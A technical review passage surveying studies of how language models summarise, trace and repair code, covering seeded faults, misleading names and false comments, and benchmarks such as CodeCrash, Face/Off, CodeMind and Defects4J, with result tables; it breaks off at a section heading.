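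Khatib and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled to follow relationships across classes and functions. The longer programs may also have contained too much for it to mention. A summary of 116 lines of code has to leave out more than a summary of 60, unless it grows in proportion, so the success rate would fall with program length even if GPT-4 had interpreted every line correctly. The lengths of the summaries would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report them. Each group also had only three programs, so one unusual program could shift a group's result considerably.

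### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on human-written code

Because GPT-4 might have an unusual advantage on programs it had helped to write, the researchers drew 50 programs at random from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people with experience of programming competitions wrote from scratch or took from non-public sources. They made three altered versions of each program, each with a different kind of fault, and had GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 summarise all 150. Only one researcher judged these summaries.

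| Kind of fault | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Most of these human-written programs are single functions, and GPT-4 did far worse on them than on the single functions it had helped to write, where it reached 76.5%. The human-written ones may be harder, or GPT-4 may find its own style of code easier to describe. Either way, knowing an algorithm too well is probably not the only reason it fails, because the problems in this collection were chosen as ones that models were unlikely to have seen in training.

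GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 faults, and 12 of those were statement mutations. Khatib and colleagues attribute the improvement to 14 months of development, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* is dated December 11, 2025, which puts the two models about 25 months apart. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, where GPT-4 had failed most often. A small check of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one sample from each of the four groups, found the same kinds of failure as with GPT-4.

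In more than 48% of the cases it passed, or roughly two in five of all the seeded faults, GPT-5.2 also used words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash" without being asked for an assessment. In most of the remaining cases it described the altered behaviour without such language, leaving the reader to notice the problem. The researchers do not report how often GPT-5.2 called the original programs faulty, so some of these remarks may come from a general tendency to criticize.

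Part of the gain could also come from longer explanations. A newer model that writes more would mention more of the code, including more of its faults, without reading the code any better.

### Omitting a detail and failing to register it

A model registers a detail if the detail affects its understanding of the code, even if its answer doesn't mention it. The summaries don't always show whether the model registered a change. For a second fault in `find`, the researchers restored the `==` but replaced `return i` with a bare `return`, so the function reaches the root but returns nothing. GPT-4 explained that the function finds the root of the set and that an item that is its own parent is the root. It did not mention the returned value for either version of the code.

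Khatib and colleagues classify this as a summary too abstract to include the change, and distinguish it from summaries that assert the original behaviour. The two are hard to tell apart here, since most people would take "finds the root" to mean that the caller receives it. The paper describes both kinds of failure but does not report how many there were of each. GPT-4's failure rate of just over half on the human-written programs is therefore an upper limit on how often it described the original behaviour instead of the altered one.

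A short summary has little room for an edge case, so someone who knows that `count_positive` also counts zeros might still write "counts the positive elements". Brevity is a weaker explanation when the fault changes the main result. In another program, the method `get_min` returned the first element of a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest element comes first. The researchers made it return the last element, which for [1, 3, 2] is 2 instead of 1. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, although a correct description would have been just as short.

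People also often want to know the code's purpose. A programmer new to a project who asks about `find` will probably get more from "it finds the root of a group" than from a description of each branch. The request to explain the code in plain English allows either answer and does not mention code review.

To separate some of these cases, the experimenter could follow the summary by asking what `find` returns when `i` is its own parent. If the model answers `i`, it has missed the bare `return`. If it answers `None`, the result is harder to interpret, because the question may have prompted it to read the line properly for the first time. To avoid pointing at the fault, the experimenter should also ask about several unchanged lines, and ask the same questions about the original program. Khatib and colleagues used a single prompt throughout, with no follow-up questions, and leave other prompts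 to later work.

GPT-4 seems able to detect many such changes when asked about them more directly. In *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, Li and Shin (2024) gave models a description and a program with a seeded fault and asked whether the two matched completely. They used 2,400 altered programs in six programming languages. GPT-4 answered correctly for more than 80% of the faults of every kind, whereas its summaries reflected 49.3% of the faults in the human-written programs. The comparison is rough, because the programs and the version of GPT-4 were different and, in Li and Shin's test, the model had a description to check the program against. Adding one worked example raised GPT-3.5's score from about 33% to 85%. A single example is unlikely to have made GPT-3.5 that much better at reading code. It may have shown the model how small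 a discrepancy counts, or made it readier to answer that the two did not match, which was the answer in the example.

A warning about a bug also changes what models put in a summary. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, had eight models summarize 164 short functions with hand-made bugs and then rewrite each function from only its name and the summary. When the request for a summary was neutral, an average of about 38% of the rewritten functions passed all the tests. When the request stated that the code contained at least one bug, the average rose to 57%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 26% to 65%. Evidently the models could supply useful information about the bugs but left it out when the request was neutral, though the warning may also have made them read the code more closely.

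A function written from a summary should be correct if the summary describes the intended behaviour, and should reproduce the bug if the summary describes the bug. In the 38% of cases where the new function was correct, the bug was therefore lost somewhere between the old code and the new. The summary may have left it out or replaced it with the intended behaviour, or the model may have written the correct function from its name. When Twist and Zhang asked the models to infer the expected functionality, the average stayed at 38%, as it would if the neutral summaries already tended to describe that functionality. One-sentence summaries did slightly worse, at 34%. They should have done better if they had dropped only the bug, so they probably lost part of the function's purpose too.

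## Code with misleading names and comments

Seeded faults change a program's behaviour but not its names or comments. Experimenters can also do the reverse by renaming everything in a working program or adding a false comment. The program's correct output stays the same, so if a model consistently gets worse at predicting it, the changed words must be the cause. Three studies used this approach to find out which words models rely on. Names, comments and stated answers all affected the models' answers, though usually less when the model reasoned in writing. None of the three studies involved finding a defect.

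### Removing the names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave GPT-4o a program that plays Minesweeper. When the code had its original names, such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. After the researchers replaced the names, GPT-4o gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. It had evidently inferred the program's purpose from the names.

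The researchers then had four models summarise programs from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names. GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference summaries, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Without the names, the average score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3, the smallest drop of the four. On LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to competition problems, scores fell by 3 to 6 points for three of the models and rose slightly for Llama 4 Maverick. The median variable name there is about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval, so the names gave the models less information to begin with.

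The reference summaries in this test state the program's purpose, so even an entirely accurate line-by-line description scores badly. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that the model misread the code. A reviewer looking for a bug might prefer the line-by-line description.

Renaming should not affect execution prediction, because a program runs the same way whatever its identifiers are called. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to reason step by step. They renamed all identifiers in four ways: with placeholders such as `var1`, with nearly identical strings, with terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and with misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The LiveCodeBench results were as follows.

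| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Misleading names reduced accuracy less than look-alike strings did for all four models, by an average of about 3 points compared with 14. If the models had simply relied on what the names suggested, misleading names should have reduced accuracy the most. Look-alike strings suggest no purpose, but they make variables easy to confuse. Most of the loss therefore looks like trouble keeping track of variables, which is a tracing error rather than a result of reading for intent.

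The ClassEval results were more mixed. Of the four, misleading names hurt Qwen3-Coder the most, lowering its score from 92.6% to 83.7%, but they lowered DeepSeek V3's by only about 1 point. Each of the 37 programs accounts for almost 3 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Names may also help a model recall an answer from its training data. To check this, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. They left out programs with few possible outputs, because matches could easily happen by chance. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3. This kind of recall differs from reading for intent, because a model that read `count_positive` for its intent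 would work out the right count for the new list.

### False comments and false answers

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false text to code and tested execution prediction on 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. They first removed the programs' existing comments. The LiveCodeBench function `minimumCost` compares each character of a string with the one before it. Wherever the two differ, it counts the characters on each side of that point and adds the smaller count to a running total. Beside the line that returns the total, the researchers put a false comment that the function turns every input into zero.

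In '0011', the only adjacent characters that differ are the second and third. There are two characters on each side of this change, so the function returns 2. A model that relies on the comment answers 0. The researchers also tested hints, which are false comments that state a wrong output for the given input. For this function, the hint was "The return value is 3".

Seventeen models first answered without written reasoning. General false comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and false hints by 11.1. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where every function was already called `f`. Much of what models learn from names therefore seems to come from the function's name. Accuracy tended to fall as the researchers inserted more false comments, which supports the view that the comments caused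 the errors.

Lam and colleagues also put the same false messages in print statements, which display text when the program runs. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell by a relative average of 23.6%, about as much as with false comments (24.1%). Written reasoning reduced the fall to only 19.6% for print statements, compared with 14.9% for comments. For false hints, it reduced the fall from 19.7% to 6.2%. A model that traces the program has to step through the print statements, and the researchers found that models often copied the false messages into their reasoning.

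Telling a model to ignore false comments made little difference unless it also reasoned in writing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 67.8% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly without false comments and 39.7% with them. Telling it to ignore them raised this to only 41.8%. When the model reasoned in writing, the instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its score on the clean code. GPT-4o, also reasoning in writing, scored 94.4% on the clean code, 87.5% with false comments, and 89.4% when told to ignore them.

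These comments are poor imitations of an author's intention. GPT-4o generated them from general instructions, and many claim that a variable is never used or that a loop has no effect, which no author would intend. The experiment shows that models defer to text inside the code even when it contradicts the line next to it, but a sensible statement of purpose might affect them more or less strongly. A false hint also fails to state a purpose, because it gives one output and no rule for working out others.

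False comments did not always lower scores. In a separate task, the researchers gave models a function and an output and asked for an input that would produce that output. General false comments slightly improved the average score when models answered without written reasoning. These questions often have several right answers, so a model that skips a branch because a comment describes it as irrelevant may still find one of them.

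### Reasoning models and the false hint

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from early 2025, running o3-mini at both low and high reasoning effort. The table gives their accuracy on LiveCodeBench and their average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | No false text | False comments | False hint | Reasoning tokens, no false text | Reasoning tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
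| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 94.4% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

The hint barely changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but with it they wrote more than twice as much before answering. The hint harmed o3-mini more at higher reasoning effort. At high effort, o3-mini could answer every question correctly on the clean code, so an inability to trace these programs doesn't explain its errors with the hint. It may have traced the code, detected the conflict and treated the hint as more likely to be right.

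A transcript from QwQ-32B shows such a conflict. The model first worked out the correct output, but the false hint led it to doubt that result and trace the code again. After several rounds, it began trying possibilities one by one and inventing explanations that might make the hint true. It ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. Reasoning this long was rare, with only 4 of the 479 questions producing more than 32,000 tokens.

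QwQ-32B makes this error after tracing the code, whereas GPT-4 misread a condition in `correct_bracketing` during its trace. QwQ-32B's doubt could be useful in a real code review, where a reviewer should report a comment that gives the value as 3 when the code returns 2. In execution prediction, the model can't report the conflict because it has to choose one value. A model that chooses the comment's value on this task might still have flagged the conflict if asked for a review.

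### Names borrowed from another program

If a model's wrong answers match what a misleading name suggests more often than chance would allow, the model must be using the name's meaning. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show this, because the new names may have removed useful information, made variables harder to follow or kept the model from recalling a memorised answer. None of these would make the model favour the meaning that the misleading name suggests. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* used the same logic when it compared wrong predictions with the output of a correct program.

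Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test called Face/Off, which tries four sets of names in a working program: the originals, similar alternatives, neutral placeholders, and names from an unrelated "donor" program. The donor names suggest a known wrong meaning, so the researchers could check whether answers moved towards it.

The four larger models they tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All four were old when the study appeared in September 2026, and none is a reasoning model.

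In one task, the model judged whether a description matched a function. GPT-4o mini accepted the correct description 76.5% of the time with the original names, 59.5% with placeholders and 39.2% with names from a donor program. The donor names could have misled the model, or they could have made it less likely to accept any description. The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which the model chose between the correct description and the donor program's description, shown side by side.

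| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With only two choices, every wrong answer is the donor's description, just as every wrong answer from a true-or-false function matches the intended output. The result is strong because of the comparison with placeholders. Three of the models chose correctly almost every time without any meaningful names, so the code alone was enough for this task. Their accuracy fell by 20 to 25 points when the code had donor names. Loss of information can't explain the drop, because the placeholders removed the same information.

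Donor names might still have confused the models generally and made them guess. A third, unrelated description would have helped separate the two explanations, since a confused model should choose it about as often as the donor's. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison using summaries of the renamed code. The summaries resembled the donor program's description more than a random one, but they resembled the correct description most of all. Part of the resemblance to the donor's description may be superficial, because the similarity measures count shared words and a summary that merely repeats a donor name will share some.

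An example from code completion shows what a complete switch looks like. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, works out how far numbers lie from their average. The researchers renamed it `even_odd_count` and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginning:

```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

GPT-3.5 Turbo continued the function by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference between the counts. For [1, 2, 3, 4] this gives 0, whereas the original function returns 1. The continuation overwrites the average computed in the first line, so the model followed the name rather than the code. With the original names or placeholders, it completed the function correctly.

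This example is less clear than it looks, because completing code requires the model to work out what the author wanted. Without the problem's description, which the researchers had withheld, a programmer who saw a function called `even_odd_count` might also decide that the first line was a mistake. Across the whole completion task, donor names lowered every model's success rate by 17 to 34% of its original value. Placeholders did much less harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them than with the original names.

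Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time and found that changing a function's name lowered summary scores more than changing a parameter's or a variable's name. Frequency does not explain the difference, because function names appeared only about once per program and parameters about three times. Unlike a variable's name, which describes one value, a function's name usually describes the whole program.

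### Where the effect shrinks

Shen and colleagues tried to make models less dependent on names. In prompts to the larger models, they either included examples of misleadingly named code with correct summaries, or warned that names might have been changed and asked the model to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Several models then wrote better summaries of code with donor names, and their summaries of the original code hardly changed. But no prompt closed the gap between the two. *CodeCrash* similarly found that telling models to ignore comments had only a weak effect.

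The researchers also trained smaller models on code with placeholder names. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the summary score on code with donor names rose from 12.3 to 16.0, but its score on normal code fell from 22.2 to 20.7. The other two models similarly improved on code with donor names and got worse on normal code. Training on an equal mix of normal and renamed code preserved more of the score on normal code but produced a smaller gain on code with donor names.

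The effect nearly disappeared when models had to identify the type of a single variable, such as a number or a list. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code, then replaced each name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type. Across three models, accuracy stayed within about 3 points of its original value, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini was more accurate with misleading names than with placeholders.

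The researchers conclude that names matter less when the answer is clear from nearby code. This is plausible, since `names = 5` stores a number whatever the variable is called. But this test changed only one name, while the others changed nearly all the names defined in the program, which may partly explain the weaker effect. The questions were also easy, and the models already scored close to perfect on many simple types.

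The result matters for seeded faults because many of them are just as local. The `>=` in `count_positive` determines whether zero passes the comparison, and a model asked about that line alone might well answer correctly. But a model reviewing the code has to identify which lines need careful reading, and a familiar function name may lead it to read none of them carefully.

### Names are usually true

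Programmers usually choose names that accurately describe what the code does. Suppose a guess based on the name is right for 95 of 100 ordinary inputs, and the model's own tracing is right for 80. When the two disagree, the guess is right more often, so relying on the name improves the model's average score even though it fails on inputs that reveal an error.

Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names also helped human programmers find semantic defects faster, although the benefit depended on the task and the programmer's experience. A good name lets the reader compare the code with its intended purpose. Shen and colleagues also cite work on "beacons", recognisable features of code that programmers use as clues to its function, which found that misleading beacons could lead programmers to a false first interpretation. They do not claim that models and people differ fundamentally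 in this respect. The models in their study also had less information than a working programmer, who can consult documentation, run tools or look at the rest of the project.

Completely false names like those in Face/Off must be rare in real projects, since nobody would accidentally name a function `even_odd_count` when it computes a deviation. Outdated comments are more realistic, and Lam and colleagues cite them as one reason for testing false text. Neither study estimates how often such text misleads models in everyday work.

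### A false name on working code

In all three experiments, the code works and the added or altered words are uninformative or false. In a missed defect, a name like `count_positive` accurately describes what the author wanted, but the code doesn't do it. A model that follows the name gives a wrong prediction in both cases, but the two cases may not be equally likely to mislead it.

A donor name contradicts the whole function, so nearly every line gives the model a chance to notice that something is wrong. In `count_positive`, only one line conflicts with the name, and it is wrong by one character. A true name on broken code could therefore be more dangerous than a donor name. But a small conflict also causes fewer errors, because a model that follows the name will still predict the right output for every list without a zero.

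The remedy also differs between working and broken code. If a model only has to predict the output of working code, removing the misleading names loses nothing essential. In broken code, removing them may also remove the reviewer's only source for the expected output, S(x), unless a failing test supplies it, as in fault localization.

A direct test would vary the function's name and its correctness independently. It would use a correct version of `count_positive` with `>` and a faulty one with `>=`, show each under its own name and as `f`, and give the reviewer the same separate statement of purpose every time. For the list [0, 3, -1], a model that reads for intent should predict the faulty version's output more accurately when the name is neutral, and should also judge that version more accurately. If the neutral name made predictions worse for both versions, the original name would be helping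 the model follow the code. The three studies cover only working code, and they measure only models' predictions, summaries and completions.

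## Repairing bugs without predicting what the buggy code does

The experiments with false names and comments used working code. *CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024; latest version April 2026) tested nine models on broken code, both on predicting what it returns and on repairing it. Every model repaired more functions than it correctly predicted the output of. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, repaired 95% and predicted 78%. A model can evidently fix a function while being wrong about what the function does, so repair is a poor test of whether the model would have noticed the bug by itself.

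### Four tasks on the same buggy functions

The functions come from HumanEvalPack, a benchmark that *OctoPack* (2023) introduced. It contains human-written correct and buggy versions of 164 functions. Liu and colleagues used only tests that the correct version passes and the buggy version fails. Their percentages fit a total of 157 functions, so seven were apparently left out.

Each model had four tasks:

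- Execution prediction: state what the buggy function returns on an error-revealing input. The prompt included a worked example of a trace but no specification.
- Writing: write the function from its description and a test.
- Shortening: rewrite a function that the researchers had padded with redundant code, making it shorter without changing its behaviour.
- Repair: fix the buggy function. The prompt announced that there was a bug, named the function, and supplied the buggy code, the description and the failing test.

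| Model | Execution prediction | Repair | Writing | Shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.63% | 99.36% | 98.09% | 96.82% |
| o4-mini | 84.71% | 98.09% | 97.45% | 92.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.44% | 96.18% | 96.82% | 95.06% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.71% | 94.90% | 91.08% | 90.74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.80% | 91.72% | 85.99% | 91.46% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 42.04% | 77.71% | 71.34% | 60.78% |
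| StarCoder2 15B | 34.39% | 61.15% | 49.39% | 62.20% |
| SemCoder-S 6.7B | 33.12% | 75.80% | 75.16% | 75.00% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 29.30% | 43.31% | 47.78% | 57.93% |

DeepSeekCoder repaired 122 of the 157 functions but correctly predicted the output of only 66, so it must have repaired at least 56 whose output it got wrong. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 27 for GPT-4-Turbo and 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

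All nine models predicted the outputs of correct HumanEval programs better than those of the buggy functions. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and GPT-4-Turbo scored between 93 and 98% on the correct programs and 12 to 16 points lower on the buggy functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 4 points lower. SemCoder-S had the largest drop, 32 points, although its developers had trained it on step-by-step explanations of program runs.

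Gu and colleagues found a similar drop in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, and reading for intent would produce such a drop. But Liu and colleagues chose the tests for the correct programs at random and used only error-revealing inputs for the buggy functions, and those inputs may have been harder to trace. They also do not report how many wrong predictions matched the intended output. Still, two reasoning models that rarely fail on correct code mispredict the output of about one in six of these short buggy functions.

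### Overlap between the tasks

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if repair requires understanding the code, a model that repairs a function should also succeed at the other three tasks on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at all four tasks on 90.44% of the functions, o4-mini on 80.25%, DeepSeek-R1 on 77.07% and CodeLlama on 5.73%. The researchers conclude that repair and code reasoning had no meaningful association before reasoning models, but that reasoning models do use code reasoning when they repair functions.

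These overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that rarely fails at any task will have a large overlap whether or not the tasks are connected. If success on each task were unrelated to success on the others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still manage all four on about 88% of the functions, o4-mini on about 75%, DeepSeek-R1 on about 74% and CodeLlama on about 3.5%. Each model's actual overlap is a few points higher, so successes cluster a little in CodeLlama as well as in the reasoning models, but most of the difference between the models comes from their scores on the individual tasks.

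Ranking the nine models by execution prediction gives almost the same order as ranking them by repair, with only SemCoder-S and StarCoder2 changing places. But models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so this doesn't show that a model uses its prediction of the output when it repairs the function.

### Right repairs with wrong explanations

The researchers then read the models' explanations for successful repairs of functions on which the model had failed at least one of the three other tasks. They judged 27 of 60 repairs suspicious where the model had failed all three, and 114 of a random sample of 288 where it had failed one or two. They attribute these suspicious repairs to shortcuts and lucky hallucinations.

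A model takes a shortcut here when it gives an output for the test without any analysis of how the code runs. A real trace that omits a step or two does not count as a shortcut. The output may even be correct, so a suspicious repair doesn't necessarily mean that the model read the code for its intent. A model might also fix an obviously wrong line without needing a trace.

The check also has no comparison group, because it left out repairs of functions on which the model had succeeded at everything. Models may skip the trace just as often in those repairs. The results for reasoning models are mixed. In the larger group, 2 of the 13 sampled repairs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were suspicious, compared with 14 of 25 by DeepSeek-R1, the highest share of any model.

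One of the suspicious repairs was of `parse_nested_parens`. The function receives groups of brackets separated by spaces and should return the deepest level of nesting in each group. It splits its input at the spaces and passes each group to a helper function, which contains the bug:

```
def parse_paren_group(s):
    depth = 0
    max_depth = 0
    for c in s:
        if c == '(':
            depth += 1
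            max_depth = max(depth, max_depth)
        else:
            max_depth -= 1
    return max_depth
```

The code should lower `depth` at a closing bracket, but it lowers `max_depth` instead. The test input was `'(()(())((())))'`, a single group whose deepest nesting is four, so the function should return [4]. Because `depth` never goes down, it counts the opening brackets. After the seventh and last one, both variables are 7. Four closing brackets follow and bring `max_depth` down to 3, so the helper returns 3 and `parse_nested_parens` returns [3].

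GPT-4 gave the output as [4] without tracing the code. It also misdiagnosed the problem as a lack of spaces separating the groups in the test string, although the function handles a single group without trouble. Its repaired code was still correct.

Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 inferred the intended behaviour from the function's name and based the repair on that. But the prompt also contained the description and the failing test, so GPT-4 could have copied the [4] from the test's expected result, and its answer is not clear evidence of reading for intent. Still, GPT-4 repaired the function correctly without establishing that the buggy code returns [3].

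Gemini 1.5 Pro made a more elaborate mistake before producing a correct repair. The function `digits` should return the product of a number's odd digits. For 5576543, that is 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 2625. The buggy line, `product *= product*int_digit`, multiplies the running product by itself as well as by the digit, so the function returns a 23-digit number.

When Gemini was asked to predict the output, it described the function as calculating the product of the odd digits, omitted one of the 5s, and answered 245. During the repair, it omitted a 5 again and got 525 in its trace, using ordinary multiplication where the code squares the running product. It also located the bug in the wrong part of the function, but its new version contained the correct line, `product *= int_digit`.

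Neither 245 nor 525 is the intended output, so a count of wrong predictions that match the intended output would leave this case out. But Gemini treated the faulty line as if it did what the author intended, then made an unrelated mistake. Such counts can miss some cases of reading for intent, and accidental matches can inflate them.

### Why the purpose can be enough

The repair prompt in *CodeMind* contains most of what a reviewer would have to work out. It includes a statement that the code is wrong, and the description and the test specify the intended behaviour. The model only has to write a function that behaves that way, which it can do even after misreading the buggy version.

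The scores fit this account. Repair in this experiment looks a lot like writing the function again with most of the answer already provided. For eight of the nine models, the repair score is within 7 points of the score for writing the function from its description. For StarCoder2, the difference is 12 points. The gap between repair and execution prediction is much wider for most models and reaches 43 points for SemCoder-S.

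Seeing the buggy code mostly helped on HumanEvalPack, whereas Gu and colleagues found that models usually did worse at repairing a counterfeit program than at writing a new one. The difference between the bugs may explain this. A HumanEvalPack bug is one small change to a correct solution, so a model can keep almost all of the code. A counterfeit program may take the wrong approach entirely, and Gu and colleagues did not tell the model which test the program had failed.

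Models repair fewer HumanEvalPack functions when they have less information about what the functions should do. Twist and Zhang asked eight models to repair such buggy functions without a description or a test, and the models fixed between 42% and 61% of them. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fixed 52%. In *CodeMind*, DeepSeekCoder 33B, an older model of about the same size, fixed 78% with the description and the test. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways.

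In a harder version, Twist and Zhang had each model repair its own failed solutions to a set of Python exercises, again without the description. When asked directly for a repair, the models fixed only 2 to 11% of the solutions. If a model misunderstood an exercise, its code was written for a different task, and anyone who infers the purpose from that code will get it wrong. Each model had also already failed these exercises even with the description, so difficulty must explain some of the low rate.

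*CodeMind* provides limited evidence about code review because every function in its repair task was buggy and the model was always told so. A model that never notices bugs unprompted could still have done well. An experiment could test whether models notice bugs by adding the correct versions of the functions, which HumanEvalPack supplies, keeping the descriptions, and removing the failing tests and the statement that the code is buggy. Since the researchers already have each model's execution predictions for the buggy functions, they could also check whether a model tends to approve the ones whose output it mispredicts.

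Coding agents, which are models that can open files, edit them and run commands, can also repair many bugs without seeing the program run. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared the same agents with and without the ability to run code. The commercial agents found the files that needed changing about equally well either way, and the number of bugs the agents resolved differed only slightly. But an agent that cannot run code can still trace its execution by reading it, so these results don't show whether the agents relied on intent.

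Liu and colleagues searched the records of 2,000 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, for phrases such as "let me trace". They found signs of reasoning about execution before an action in 419 runs (20.95%). A keyword search can miss reasoning that is worded differently, and it does not check whether the agent's statements about the code were true.

### Tracing and repair on Java bugs

HumanEval functions are short enough for a model to rewrite entirely, which is rarely practical in a large project. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (September 2026), Cai, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tools on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects with the developers' fixes and tests. The models received the functions that the developers had changed to fix each bug, so they did not have to find them in the project.

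In a baseline, the model received only these functions and had to correct them. The three main tasks each combined a repair with a question about behaviour:

- Identify the triggering tests. The model received up to 300 tests at a time and had to name the ones that fail because of the bug.
- Predict line coverage. The model received the failing tests and had to list the lines that they run in the buggy functions, then write a patch, then list the lines that the same tests run in the patched functions.
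- Write additional tests. The model received the same failing tests and had to write a patch, followed by new tests that expose the bug.

The table gives F1 scores for line coverage. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model lists lines that do not run or leaves out lines that do. "Fails" means the patch compiled but failed at least one of the developers' tests.

| Model | Buggy code, patch passes | Buggy code, patch fails | Patched code, patch passes | Patched code, patch fails |
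|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.866 | 0.767 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.707 | 0.482 |

All three models predicted coverage better on bugs they later repaired. On the buggy code, the difference ranged from 0.04 for Claude to 0.12 for GPT-5. It was about twice as large on the patched code.

The larger difference, on the patched code, is less informative because reading for intent would produce a difference there even if the model did no tracing. A model that assumes its own patch works will list the lines that a working patch would run. Those are probably the lines that do run if the patch passes the tests, but they may not be if it fails.

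A model can also predict line coverage correctly while being wrong about the output. The correct and buggy versions of `parse_nested_parens` run the same lines on every input, since the bug only changes which variable one line lowers. A model could therefore predict the coverage perfectly and still wrongly predict that the buggy version returns `[4]`. Line coverage is more sensitive to bugs that make the program take the wrong branch. Of 44 very poor predictions that Cai and colleagues inspected, 39 involved branches such as `if` and `else`. They do not report whether the models had predicted the branch that correct code would have taken.

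Identifying the triggering tests is closer to noticing a defect, because the model must work out which inputs make the code depart from what the tests expect. The models did this poorly. GPT-5 named exactly the right tests for 41% of the bugs and Claude for 23%. The difference in scores between repaired and unrepaired bugs was much larger than it was for line coverage. GPT-5's F1 was 0.607 on the bugs it repaired and 0.214 on the rest, and the other two models showed a similar gap.

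The scoring may have widened that gap. When a bug had more than 300 relevant tests, the researchers split them across several prompts, and the model had to write a passing patch in every prompt that contained a triggering test. Bugs with few relevant tests are easier on both measures, because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from and needs fewer successful patches.

The split prompts also allow a comparison like the one in *CodeMind*. For 404 bugs, some prompts contained a triggering test and others did not. GPT-5 repaired 172 of these bugs from prompts with a triggering test, and it could repair 113 of the 172 without being shown the failure. It still had the information that there was a bug, and the other tests in the prompt gave some indication of what the code was for.

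Knowing what a project should do was not enough to fix most of these bugs. In the baseline, the patches passed the developers' tests for only 21 to 26% of the bugs. Cai and colleagues also inspected 812 patches from the three main tasks by hand and judged 72.7% of them faulty, including some that had passed all the tests. In nearly half of the faulty patches, the model had changed code that was not the cause of the bug.

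The prompts for line coverage and for additional tests can be compared more directly because they supplied the same functions and failing tests. Only the coverage prompt made the model work through the execution before it wrote the patch.

| Model | Passing patches, baseline | Passing patches, additional tests | Passing patches, line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
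| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 46.5% | 55.9% |

The coverage prompt raised the share of bugs repaired by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 9 for GPT-5 and only 2 for Claude. These gains are better evidence than the F1 scores that tracing helps repair, because both columns cover the same bugs. But the coverage prompt also made the models write more before the patch, and having to produce new tests in the other condition may have taken effort away from the repair.

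### Could easier bugs explain both results?

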